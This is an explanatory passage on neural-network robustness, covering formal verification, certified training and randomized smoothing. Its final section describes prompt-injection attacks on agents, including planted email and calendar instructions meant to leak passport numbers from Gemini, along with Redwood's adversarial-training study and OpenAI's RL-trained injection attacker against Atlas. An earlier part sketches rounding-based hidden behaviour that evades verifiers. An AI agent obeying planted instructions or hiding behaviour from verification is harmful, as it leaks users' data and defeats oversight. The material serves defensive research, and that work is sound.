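The gap between a network's accuracy under attack and its certified accuracy determines how precisely a developer knows its robust risk. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against ten PGD steps at ε = 8/255. The network kept 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, but a modern verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could not certify any of the first 500 test images. As far as anyone can prove, the true robust accuracy on those images could be zero. Networks that De Palma trained to be certifiable kept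 36.4% under AutoAttack on average, and the verifier certified 35.1%. The PGD-trained network may well be more robust, but the developer knows the robust accuracy to within about a point only for the certifiable networks.

### Bounds from intervals

Interval bound propagation, the simplest verification method, replaces every number in the network with a range and works out the ranges layer by layer. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show it:

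```
h1     = relu(x1 + x2)
h2     = relu(x1 − x2)
output = h1 − h2 + 0.7
```

The network classifies an input as positive when its output is above zero. The input is (1, 0), its correct label is positive, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.25. So x1 lies in [0.75, 1.25] and x2 in [−0.25, 0.25].

The sum x1 + x2 lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and so does the difference x1 − x2. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output is then at least 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.7 = −0.3 and at most 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.7. This range includes negative values, so the intervals don't prove that the output stays positive.

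The lower limit is too low because it combines values that cannot occur together. For h1 to be 0.5, x1 must be 0.75, but for h2 to be 1.5, x1 must be 1.25. Interval arithmetic loses the information that the two units share their inputs. A verifier that keeps the formulas instead of the ranges finds that

```
output = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.7 = 2·x2 + 0.7
```

which lies between 0.2 and 1.2. The output is positive everywhere in the perturbation set, and this is a certificate.

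### Linear relaxation

Exact formulas were available here because neither ReLU changed its behaviour within the perturbation set. If the number a that enters a ReLU can be negative or positive, no single linear formula describes the unit. Linear relaxation then encloses it between two straight lines. If a ranges from l (below zero) to u (above zero),

```
s·a  ≤  relu(a)  ≤  u·(a − l)/(u − l)      for any slope s from 0 to 1
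```

Suppose the input to the same network is (0.2, 0) and the attacker may change each coordinate by 0.3. Now x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both range from −0.4 to 0.8, and the intervals give a lower limit of 0 − 0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1. For a better limit, the verifier uses the lower line for h1, because h1 raises the output, and the upper line for h2, because h2 lowers it. With s = 2/3 this gives

```
output  ≥  (2/3)(x1 + x2) − (2/3)(x1 − x2) − 0.267 + 0.7
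        =  (4/3)·x2 + 0.433
        ≥  0.033
```

which proves the answer. A slope of 0 or 1 would have given −0.1, no better than the intervals.

α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier of recent years, chooses these slopes by gradient ascent. Stopping too early can make an attack miss an error, but it only gives a verifier a weaker limit, since every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid one. Imperfect optimisation can cost the developer a certificate but cannot produce a false one.

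### Branch and bound

The output's true minimum in this example is 0.1, so the lower limit from the relaxation is still below the true minimum. If the constant in the network were 0.65 instead of 0.7, the network would still be correct, because the true minimum would be 0.05. But the relaxation would not be enough to prove this, because the best slope would give a lower limit of about −0.017.

Branch and bound resolves such cases by splitting the problem at an undecided ReLU. If x1 − x2 is positive or zero, h2 equals x1 − x2 exactly, and the slope-1 lower line for h1 gives an output of at least 2·x2 + 0.65, which is never below 0.05. If x1 − x2 is negative, h2 is zero and the output is at least 0.65. Both lower bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof.

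Given unlimited time, this method always either proves a ReLU network robust or finds an input that the model gets wrong. Verifiers with this property are called complete. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear in each remaining case, and the verifier can calculate the minimum exactly. But k undecided units can produce up to 2^k cases, or about 10^15 for fifty units. In practice, verifiers drop a case as soon as its limit is good enough, so success depends on how many splits that takes.

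### Why exact verification is NP-hard

No known method avoids this growth on every network, because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles such as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. In 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause at once. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can check a formula with two kinds of expression:

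```
relu(1 − a − b − (1 − c))     is 0 if "a or b or not c" holds, 1 if it fails
relu(a) − relu(2a − 1)        for a in [0, 1], is 0 only if a is exactly 0 or 1
```

One output adds up the expressions for all the clauses, and another adds up the expressions for all the variables. The formula has a solution exactly when both outputs are zero at some point in the cube where every input lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

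Verifiers still solve many such puzzles. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of a hundred networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the competing programs answered all hundred correctly, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

### The 2026 verification competition

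The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 tasks in 24 groups. Each task consisted of a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should satisfy. The networks ranged from a controller with a few hundred parameters to VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million. A program earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

α,β-CROWN won with 3,164 solved tasks, 1,982 of them proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 and no wrong answers. Its two developers created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on some of the groups.

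| Networks | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample found | Not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 residual networks, up to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet residual network, 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small CIFAR-10 vision transformers, under 80,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet networks trained to be certifiable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
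| VGG-16, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The organisers and participants selected many of these tasks for their difficulty, so the shares do not estimate how often verification succeeds in general, but they show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 was by far the largest network, but some of its tasks allowed changes to only a single pixel, and a small perturbation set leaves few ReLUs undecided. The transformers were tiny, with two or three layers, and the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, yet more than a third of their tasks remained unresolved after 100 seconds.

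One group of 60 tasks tested the verifiers themselves. Its designers built some networks to contain errors that PGD rarely finds. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples in 45 of these tasks but gave one wrong answer. PyRAT, which came third overall, found valid counterexamples in 7. Across the whole track, the fourth-placed program, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

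The competition's rules count a proof as correct unless another program produces a valid counterexample. A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other tasks, though it may have been better on these networks. The designers had removed nearly all images on which a strong PGD attack succeeded, so other programs had little chance of exposing a false proof. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a bug in a verifier's code could produce a false certificate that may go undetected.

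### Training with interval bounds

Since verifiers can certify so little of a PGD-trained network, researchers train networks with certification in mind. The original approach uses interval bounds in the training loss. For each wrong class j, the intervals give a lower limit m_j on the amount by which the correct class beats it anywhere in U(x). Cross-entropy calculated from these limits,

```
interval loss = ln(1 + sum over wrong classes j of exp(−m_j))
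```

is never below the highest loss in U(x). If it falls below ln 2, the model is therefore correct on all of U(x).

This reliability comes with lower accuracy because the loss also penalises errors that cannot occur. In the first example above, the intervals made the output range twice as wide as it really is, and the excess tends to grow with every layer. Training can reduce the excess by making the weights smaller or by avoiding units whose effects cancel, but both restrict what the network can compute. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that, at 2/255, a network trained on intervals alone classified 67.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 88.7% for a PGD-trained network.

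Tighter bounds would seem to be the obvious remedy, but training on them has generally given worse results. The usual explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise. Researchers instead found a compromise between the two kinds of training. In its simplest form, the method known as MTL-IBP, the developer minimises

```
(1 − w) · (loss at the input PGD found)  +  w · (interval loss)
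```

The true worst-case loss lies between the PGD loss and the interval loss. If PGD finds a loss of 0.5, the interval loss is 20 and its weight w is 0.01, the combined loss is about 0.7. A small weight is enough to keep the network's intervals from growing too wide, while the network learns to classify mainly from the PGD loss. A related method, SABR, calculates intervals only for a small box around the input that PGD found.

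These combined losses are no longer upper limits on the true loss, so a low value does not prove that a network is robust. Any proof of robustness has to come from branch and bound after training. Ladner and colleagues report that this takes up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images on networks trained with MTL-IBP.

| Network | ε | Certified | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
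|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% to 36.8% |

The last column adds the undecided images to the certified ones, since the verifier might have proved any of them with more time. At 2/255, the wide network has the lower certified accuracy but could be the more robust of the two. Its undecided images alone took almost 400 hours of computing. At 8/255, the verifier determined the true robust accuracy almost exactly, which no attack can do. However, that accuracy is about half the 73% to 75% that the best adversarially trained networks achieve under attack.

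### Learning from a robust teacher

Two papers from 2026 try to recover some of the lost accuracy by training the certifiable network to imitate a PGD-trained teacher network. De Palma's method penalises differences between the certifiable network's last-hidden-layer features, computed over attacked inputs and interval bounds, and the teacher's features on the original image. Over six repetitions at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%, both by more than the variation between runs. At 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images rose by about one percentage point and certified accuracy hardly changed.

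Melis and colleagues instead train the student network to imitate the teacher's class probabilities, giving the student the attacked input and the teacher the original. They leave the interval loss unchanged. Most of the figures in their CIFAR-10 comparison come from earlier publications.

| Training loss | Unaltered images, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Unaltered images, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
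| Intervals only | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| PGD and intervals | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| The same, with a teacher's features | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| Intervals and a teacher's probabilities | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |

Melis and colleagues also retrained De Palma's method in their own set-up, where its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.8%, 5.4 points below theirs. However, they used a different teacher and the settings chosen for their own method, and the retrained version scored well below De Palma's published result. Their method leads that published result by half a point.

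The teachers are almost impossible to certify. At 2/255, De Palma's verifier certified the teacher on 1.2% of images, and Melis and colleagues could not certify any of their teachers on any of the first ten images. The students' improvement still depends on the teacher's robustness, since De Palma found that teachers with ordinary training gave worse results. This suggests that PGD-trained networks have learned something useful about robust classification, even though nobody can prove how robust they are.

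### Tuning and luck

Differences of half a point are small compared with the effect of tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, gave four methods the same automated search over learning rates, schedules, loss weights and attack settings, with 300 trials per benchmark. For each method, they recorded the best available combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy rather than a single result. Older methods did much better than their published results, with CROWN-IBP gaining nearly six points on unaltered images at 2/255. At 8/255, all four methods gave broadly similar results, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress there has stalled. The table above is consistent with this, since the oldest and newest losses differ by half a point of certified accuracy.

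They also examined the field's habit of choosing these settings on the test images. Choosing them on held-out training images instead gave worse test results in every comparison. The held-out images made up a fifth of the training set, so having less training data may explain part of the difference. But one would expect worse results anyway. A certificate for a test image is valid however the developer chose the network, but when the settings are chosen on the test images, the share of those images that is certified tends to overestimate the share for new images.

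The share of inputs that a verifier can certify can also depend on the random seed, which determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the seed. Their ordinary accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points, but the share of 100 test images certified at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On a set of Mars photographs labelled for frost, the standard deviation of the certified share reached 11.8 points.

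Le and Cao argue that this variation casts doubt on eleven papers that reported smaller improvements without confidence intervals. The comparison is not quite fair, because Le and Cao trained their networks with ordinary cross-entropy. Melis and colleagues trained networks to be certifiable and reached 94.0% certified accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, more than forty times the size of change at which Le and Cao found the largest variation. De Palma's 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, based on six seeds, were at most ±0.5 percentage points. Training for certification seems to remove most of the variation, at least on CIFAR-10.

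A developer might train several networks and release the one with the most certificates. Le and Cao tested how well such a choice would generalize to other images by splitting their 100 images into halves and comparing the ten networks' results on each. The correlation between halves was at least 0.97 on MNIST but as low as 0.31 on the Mars photographs, so a network that did best on one half of those photographs was often unremarkable on the other.

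### Randomized smoothing

All the methods so far analyse the inside of the network, which becomes harder as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this by certifying a vote. The network classifies many noisy copies of the input, as in the remedy against backdoors described earlier, and the most common answer wins. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Let p, above one half, be the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the correct class. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

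```
R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

can alter the majority, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst network consistent with p. An attacker who moves the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. The vote falls fastest if the network is wrong everywhere beyond a flat boundary at right angles to this movement. For a share p of the copies to be on the correct side, the boundary must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original input. Moving the input that far towards the boundary puts the centre of the cloud on it, and exactly half the copies are then wrong. No other network with the same p loses votes faster, so the certificate holds for networks of any size and design.

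Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the developer estimates it from a sample. The calculation resembles the held-out test in the previous section. If all n noisy copies receive the same class, p is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. (The developer should decide in advance which class to test, using a separate sample.)

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit on p | Radius with σ = 0.5 |
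|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 688 | 0.990 | 1.16 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

If the true p is 0.99, about one copy in a hundred will disagree, and the developer needs more than 688 copies to establish the same limit. The certificates are also only probably correct, and at 99.9% confidence, up to about ten in 10,000 could be false.

The certificate covers the majority vote, not the network itself, so the released system must vote on every input. If each vote runs the network a thousand times, the system needs a thousand times the computing power. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to certifiable networks, describes this extra computation as a strong obstacle to practical use. Even with a thousand runs, the sampled vote can occasionally differ from the true majority.

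Smoothing also suits some perturbation sets better than others. The standard CIFAR-10 benchmark allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, which can add up to a Euclidean length of 1.74. A radius of 1.16 covers changes of only about 5/255 per pixel value. To cover 8/255 with the same noise, p must be about 0.99975, and showing this takes about 27,000 copies that all receive the same label. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also lowers p by making the pictures harder to recognise.

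### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than L·r. If a network's class scores have a known constant L for Euclidean distance, the certificate takes one line:

```
certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)
```

If a network has Lipschitz constant L, changing its input by a distance r moves its vector of scores by at most L·r, which changes the difference between any two scores by at most √2·L·r. The network's answer cannot change while this bound is smaller than the gap between its top two scores. If those scores are 3 and 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41. Once L is known, the developer can calculate the radius from a single run of the network, and the result does not depend on chance.

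Most ordinary networks have a Lipschitz constant, but multiplying the constants of the layers gives a bound far too large to be useful. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about a million, which shrinks the certified radius in the example to about a millionth. Developers therefore build networks in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, so that the product is also at most 1. ReLU already satisfies this. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

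Brau and colleagues describe three ways to control this factor. The developer can add a penalty for stretching to the training loss, which brings the constant close to 1 without guaranteeing it. The developer can instead pass the trained parameters through a formula that always yields a suitable matrix, for example by dividing the matrix by its largest stretching factor. The third option is to start with matrices that only rotate or reflect vectors and restrict each training step to preserve this property. Training must also widen the gap between the top scores, since a network with L = 1 and a tiny gap has a valid but useless certificate. A loss that penalises every training input whose certified radius is below the target ε can do this.

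For the standard benchmark's limits on how much each pixel may change, the comparison by Melis and colleagues includes SortNet, a network without ReLUs that has a built-in bound of this kind. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 40.4%, the highest in the comparison and more than four points above the best ReLU network. It reaches only 56.9% at 2/255, against 65.1%, and 18.2% on TinyImageNet at 1/255, against 28.2%. A built-in bound therefore helps most when the attacker may make larger changes, which is where progress with interval training has stalled.

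The approach does not yet work well for transformers. Their central operation, attention, computes its weights from the same input it applies them to, so no fixed constant limits how much it can amplify a change in that input. Researchers have built versions of attention that have such a limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The transformers of Wu and colleagues are among the most robust CIFAR-10 networks under attack, so a developer who wants this kind of certificate has to give up one of the best available designs.

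### Changes outside the perturbation set

A certificate covers every attack inside U(x), including attacks that nobody has invented, but none outside it, so its usefulness depends heavily on the choice of U(x). In one group of VNN-COMP 2026 tasks, U(x) contains the pictures that a robot's camera would take after a slight movement. α,β-CROWN certified 93 of 100 cases, but the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much smaller than a real robot's camera will make.

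The other group concerns small classifiers that recognise, for example, when a person asks a chatbot whether it is human. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, converted all the versions into lists of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them as the perturbation set. α,β-CROWN certified 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found errors in the other 662. But a new rewording may fall outside the certified box, and some of the errors may be at points that correspond to no actual sentence. For text, proving robustness within a box is easier than establishing that the box contains the sentences people will write.

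### Inputs that nobody tested

The certificates of a released image classifier cover only its test images, and users will submit others. Extending the result to new inputs takes a statistical argument, as it did for failed attacks, but the conclusion is stronger. If a developer fixes a network, then draws 10,000 fresh images and certifies 35% of them, the robust risk is at most about 66% with 95% confidence. Tests with PGD or AutoAttack cannot establish such an upper bound because they give only lower bounds on robust risk. The bound on average loss by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, described earlier, also limits robust risk, but it is useful only for very small changes.

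If certificates can be computed quickly enough, the system can also calculate one for each input it receives. A network with a Lipschitz bound can do this in a single run, whereas branch and bound may need minutes for each input. No correct label is available when the system receives an input, so the certificate shows only that the answer is stable, and Brau and colleagues stress that a stable answer can be wrong. Stability is still useful against an attacker. Suppose an attacker has changed x into z, by at most ε, and the system certifies that its answer is the same everywhere within ε of z. That region includes x, so the attack has not changed the model's answer. The system could refuse to answer whenever it has no certificate, though an attacker could then deliberately cause refusals.

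When a network has only a few inputs, a verifier can check whole regions of the input space instead of just the surroundings of individual examples. One long-standing benchmark in the competition uses networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. Their inputs are five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and the properties to be verified cover large ranges of those numbers. Another group of tasks covers all the states in which a control system may operate, which have two to six dimensions. Image classifiers cannot be verified this way, because an image has thousands of dimensions and no simple formula defines which pixel combinations show a cat.

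### The verified network and the deployed one

Most verifiers assume that the network computes with exact real numbers. Released networks round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting before adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors may add the terms of a long sum in different orders, depending on the hardware, the software and the number of inputs they process together.

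In an ordinary network the effect is usually tiny, but a network's supplier can exploit it. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that the deployed model differs mathematically from the one that verifiers analyse, and that an attacker can design behaviour that appears only in particular deployment environments. As with the sum above, a hidden unit could compute 0 on one machine and 1 on another, and the rest of the network could give a different answer depending on the result. More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not help, since the released network would still round.

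Ordinary networks can also cause difficulties when a proof is close to failing. Le and Cao report that the same task gave different results on different hardware in the 2025 verification competition, and that verifiers gave wrong verdicts in 3% of cases on a benchmark designed to test rounding. For 2026, the organisers checked every counterexample on one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes scoring reproducible but cannot settle the closest cases for other software.

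One precaution is to require a larger margin. If rounding changes each class score by at most η in the environments where the network will run, a certificate still holds when the correct class's score exceeds every other by more than 2η throughout the perturbation set. The developer must calculate η for every order of operations that might occur, and η would be very large for a network built to exploit rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for Lipschitz certificates. Storing the weights with fewer bits to make the network smaller or faster changes it much more than rounding does, so a developer who does this after verification has to verify the network again.

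## Language models: training and testing before release, repair afterwards

A certificate needs an exact description of the changes an attacker may make, and nobody has such a description for language models. The two kinds of attack that matter most are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user words a harmful request so that the model answers it. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email or a web page. For a jailbreak, the perturbation set would contain every text that makes the same harmful request, and for a prompt injection it would contain every document that carries a planted instruction. Because no formula defines either set, a person or another model has to judge what each text means, and either can be wrong.

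Text also comes in discrete units called tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker cannot shift a token slightly as PGD shifts a pixel value by 1/255. A gradient may suggest which token to replace, but a step along it usually lands on a value that matches no token. The main obstacle for the attacker is the lack of a reliable gradient to follow, rather than the number of possibilities. A planted instruction of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^100 versions, far fewer than a CIFAR-10 image has when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255.

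The attackers are people, programs and other language models, and they change methods when one fails. A guarantee against one attacker with a fixed method would cover few of the attacks on a released model, so developers rely on experiments.

### Redwood's story filter

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a controlled attempt by Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, to make a text classifier that almost never fails. The task was to continue a story without introducing an injury. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters then estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded the sentence if the estimate was above a threshold. If the classifier accepted a sentence that did introduce an injury, that counted as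 a catastrophe, and attackers could write any text they liked to try to cause one.

The first classifier learned from 166,210 examples that contractors had labelled. Three rounds of attack followed, with training after each:

1. Contractors wrote sentences that they considered injurious and the classifier did not. This gave 1,492 training examples, of which the labellers judged only 46% injurious.
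2. GPT-3, a general language model, paraphrased these examples. The researchers kept the 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted, and labellers judged 21% of them injurious.
3. Contractors rewrote sentences with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements, which gave another 4,904 examples, 62% of them injurious.

Many of the attacker's apparent successes were not errors by the classifier. This problem hardly arises when an attacker changes pixels by at most 8/255. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed one ordinary training example for each new one they added, so every classifier learned from the same number of examples.

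The system discarded any sentence that the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of containing an injury. Even with this strict threshold, human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. The table compares the first classifier with the one trained on all three rounds and gives 95% intervals for the times.

| Measure | First classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
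| Injurious test sentences accepted | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless test sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 min (12–14) | 26 min (24–29) |
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 min (16–24) | 44 min (31–67) |

Adversarial training doubled the work of finding a failure, but an attacker with the tool and an eight-hour day could still expect to find about eighteen. On randomly drawn stories it made no visible difference. Most of the reliability there came from the strict threshold: of the 2,447 injurious sentences among the 100,033 in the random test, the first classifier had already let through only two. The test was too small to show a moderate improvement, because two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

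The last classifier was also right about most examples that contractors had written against earlier versions. Examples written against the last classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, which suggests that its remaining failures were already present in those versions and that training had not fixed them.

Later in 2022, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* judged the results much more harshly. The team had hoped for a system in which nobody could find a failure, and conceded that its first announcement had been too positive. After publication, one member took about 40 minutes to produce a blatantly injurious sentence that the classifier accepted. The classifier had also not learned its adversarial examples well. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers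 had judged about two thirds of them injurious.

Redwood Research suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' examples. Such a gain would disappear against an attacker with a different style. The contractors had also written mostly borderline cases. Many reused one simple tactic because the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. The procedure by Montasser and colleagues avoids such repetition by changing the predictor after every successful attack. Redwood proposed many small rounds of attack and retraining, with rewards for finding the worst failures.

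Redwood also concluded that its task was unsuitable. A small model can accept a sentence describing an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence, and a larger model would fix that without any progress on robustness. Redwood moved on to simpler tasks that a program could check, which made each round much faster. It had also tried and failed to train a language model as the attacker. Model developers later succeeded, and used automated attackers to train products already in wide use.

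### Training Gemini against planted instructions

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 against attacks on agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. In the tests, a user asks the agent to summarise an email or a calendar entry that contains a planted instruction to send the attacker private data, such as a passport number. An attack counts as successful only if the agent makes a working tool call containing the right data.

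The attacker doesn't know the conversation or the data, so one planted text has to work in many conversations. This makes the published success rate a different quantity from the robust risk. For a planted text t and a random conversation c,

```
success rate of t      =  Pr over c [ the agent follows t in c ]
best universal attack  =  max over t of the success rate of t
robust risk            =  Pr over c [ the agent follows at least one t in c ]
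```

The success rate of the best universal attack cannot exceed the robust risk, and it may be much lower. If one text works in half of all conversations and another works in the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, while the robust risk is 100%. An attacker who knew something about the victim could pick the right text.

To build the training data, the developers generated varied conversations involving many tools and kinds of private data, then used their attack programs to produce thousands of planted texts that succeeded as attacks. They produced a safe response to each by adding a warning to the model's instructions, and kept only responses that carried out the user's request and ignored the planted one. They trained Gemini to imitate these responses and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying examples of it.

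The developers tested the new model with three attack programs, each run afresh against it. TAP and Actor Critic write ordinary language, while Beam Search assembles tokens that need not make sense. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. All figures are for passport numbers.

| Tool | Attack program | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
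| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average over the six rows fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the program that works best, and against the calendar tool the highest success rate fell only from 100% to 94.6%. Unlike Redwood's comparison, these figures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 differs from 2.0 in many other ways. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability probably made the ordinary-language attacks harder to resist. They had previously seen that models better at following instructions can be easier to attack.

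Testing only with old attacks would have made Gemini 2.5 look much more robust. The developers collected 1,799 prompts containing planted texts that the attack programs had optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, but a new search could still find a text that worked against Gemini 2.5 in almost every conversation.

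A new search against the defended model isn't always a stronger test than reusing texts optimised against the undefended one. The developers tried eight added defences on Gemini 2.0 with all three attack programs. The reused texts did better in eight of the 24 combinations, and attacking the defended model directly did at least as well in the other 16. Shi and colleagues suspect that the cause is a counterpart of gradient masking. Testers therefore need to use both kinds of attack.

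One of the eight defences was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, that told the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test with TAP, it did far more than adversarial training:

| Model | Success without the warning | Success with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% | 6.2% |

However, the warning suits this test unusually well. Users sometimes want an agent to share private data with somebody they trust, and the warning forbids that. Shi and colleagues also expect the warning to work less well against attacks that take several steps, since their tests involved only one extra tool call.

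Adversarial training did not noticeably reduce general performance, although some earlier work on language models had found a small loss, as is usual with image classifiers. The developers do not regard the problem as solved. They used the same attack programs in training and testing, so they cannot quantify the protection against other attacks, and they expect successful attacks to remain possible.

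### Perturbing activations instead of text

A developer can avoid the search through text by attacking the numbers inside the model. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and every later layer produces further lists, called activations. Unlike tokens, these numbers can change smoothly, so a gradient attack such as PGD can work on them. Let g be the part of the model up to some layer and f the rest. The developer then solves

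```
minimise over θ:  average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L( f(g(x) + δ), y ) ]
```

where y is the desired response and r limits the size of the change. If the model responds as desired for every δ up to r, it does so for every text of the same length whose activations lie within r of g(x). Nobody has to find those texts first.

Suppose the activations are just two numbers, g(x) is (0, 0) and r is 1. A reworded request with activations (0.6, 0.6) is at a distance of 0.85, so the training objective covers it. One with activations (2, 1) is at a distance of 2.24 and may still succeed. Most points within the radius don't correspond to any text, so a large r makes the model resist many changes that no attacker could produce, which may make it worse at ordinary tasks. The search for δ can also miss the worst change, just as PGD can when it searches for changes to an image.

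Published results are encouraging but do not settle how far the method generalizes. According to Shi and colleagues, Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) perturbed embeddings because searching through text during training took too much computation. A second loss term preserved the model's usefulness. Robustness to the perturbed embeddings could carry over to attacks that change text, even though training had included no text attacks. Casper and colleagues (2024) instead perturbed hidden layers, a method called latent adversarial training, to target failures the developer has no examples of, including backdoors. Whether a new attack falls within the radius used in training depends on how far it moves the activations. That distance is also the unknown quantity in Dai and colleagues' bound on unforeseen attacks.

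### An attacker that improves with the model

OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for its user. Fortune (2025) reported in October 2025, soon after the browser's launch, that users had demonstrated successful prompt injections. By then, OpenAI had built systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attacker of the kind that Redwood had failed to build. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to plant instructions for the browser agent. The attacker can try a draft in a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, and can then revise the draft, several times if needed. It found ways to make the agent carry out harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, including strategies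 that had not appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

OpenAI then trained the agent on these attacks, giving priority to those that still succeeded, and sent the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI changed the surrounding safeguards at the same time. The account shows that OpenAI could find and repair weaknesses in a released product, but it gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers cannot tell how much harder the product became to attack.

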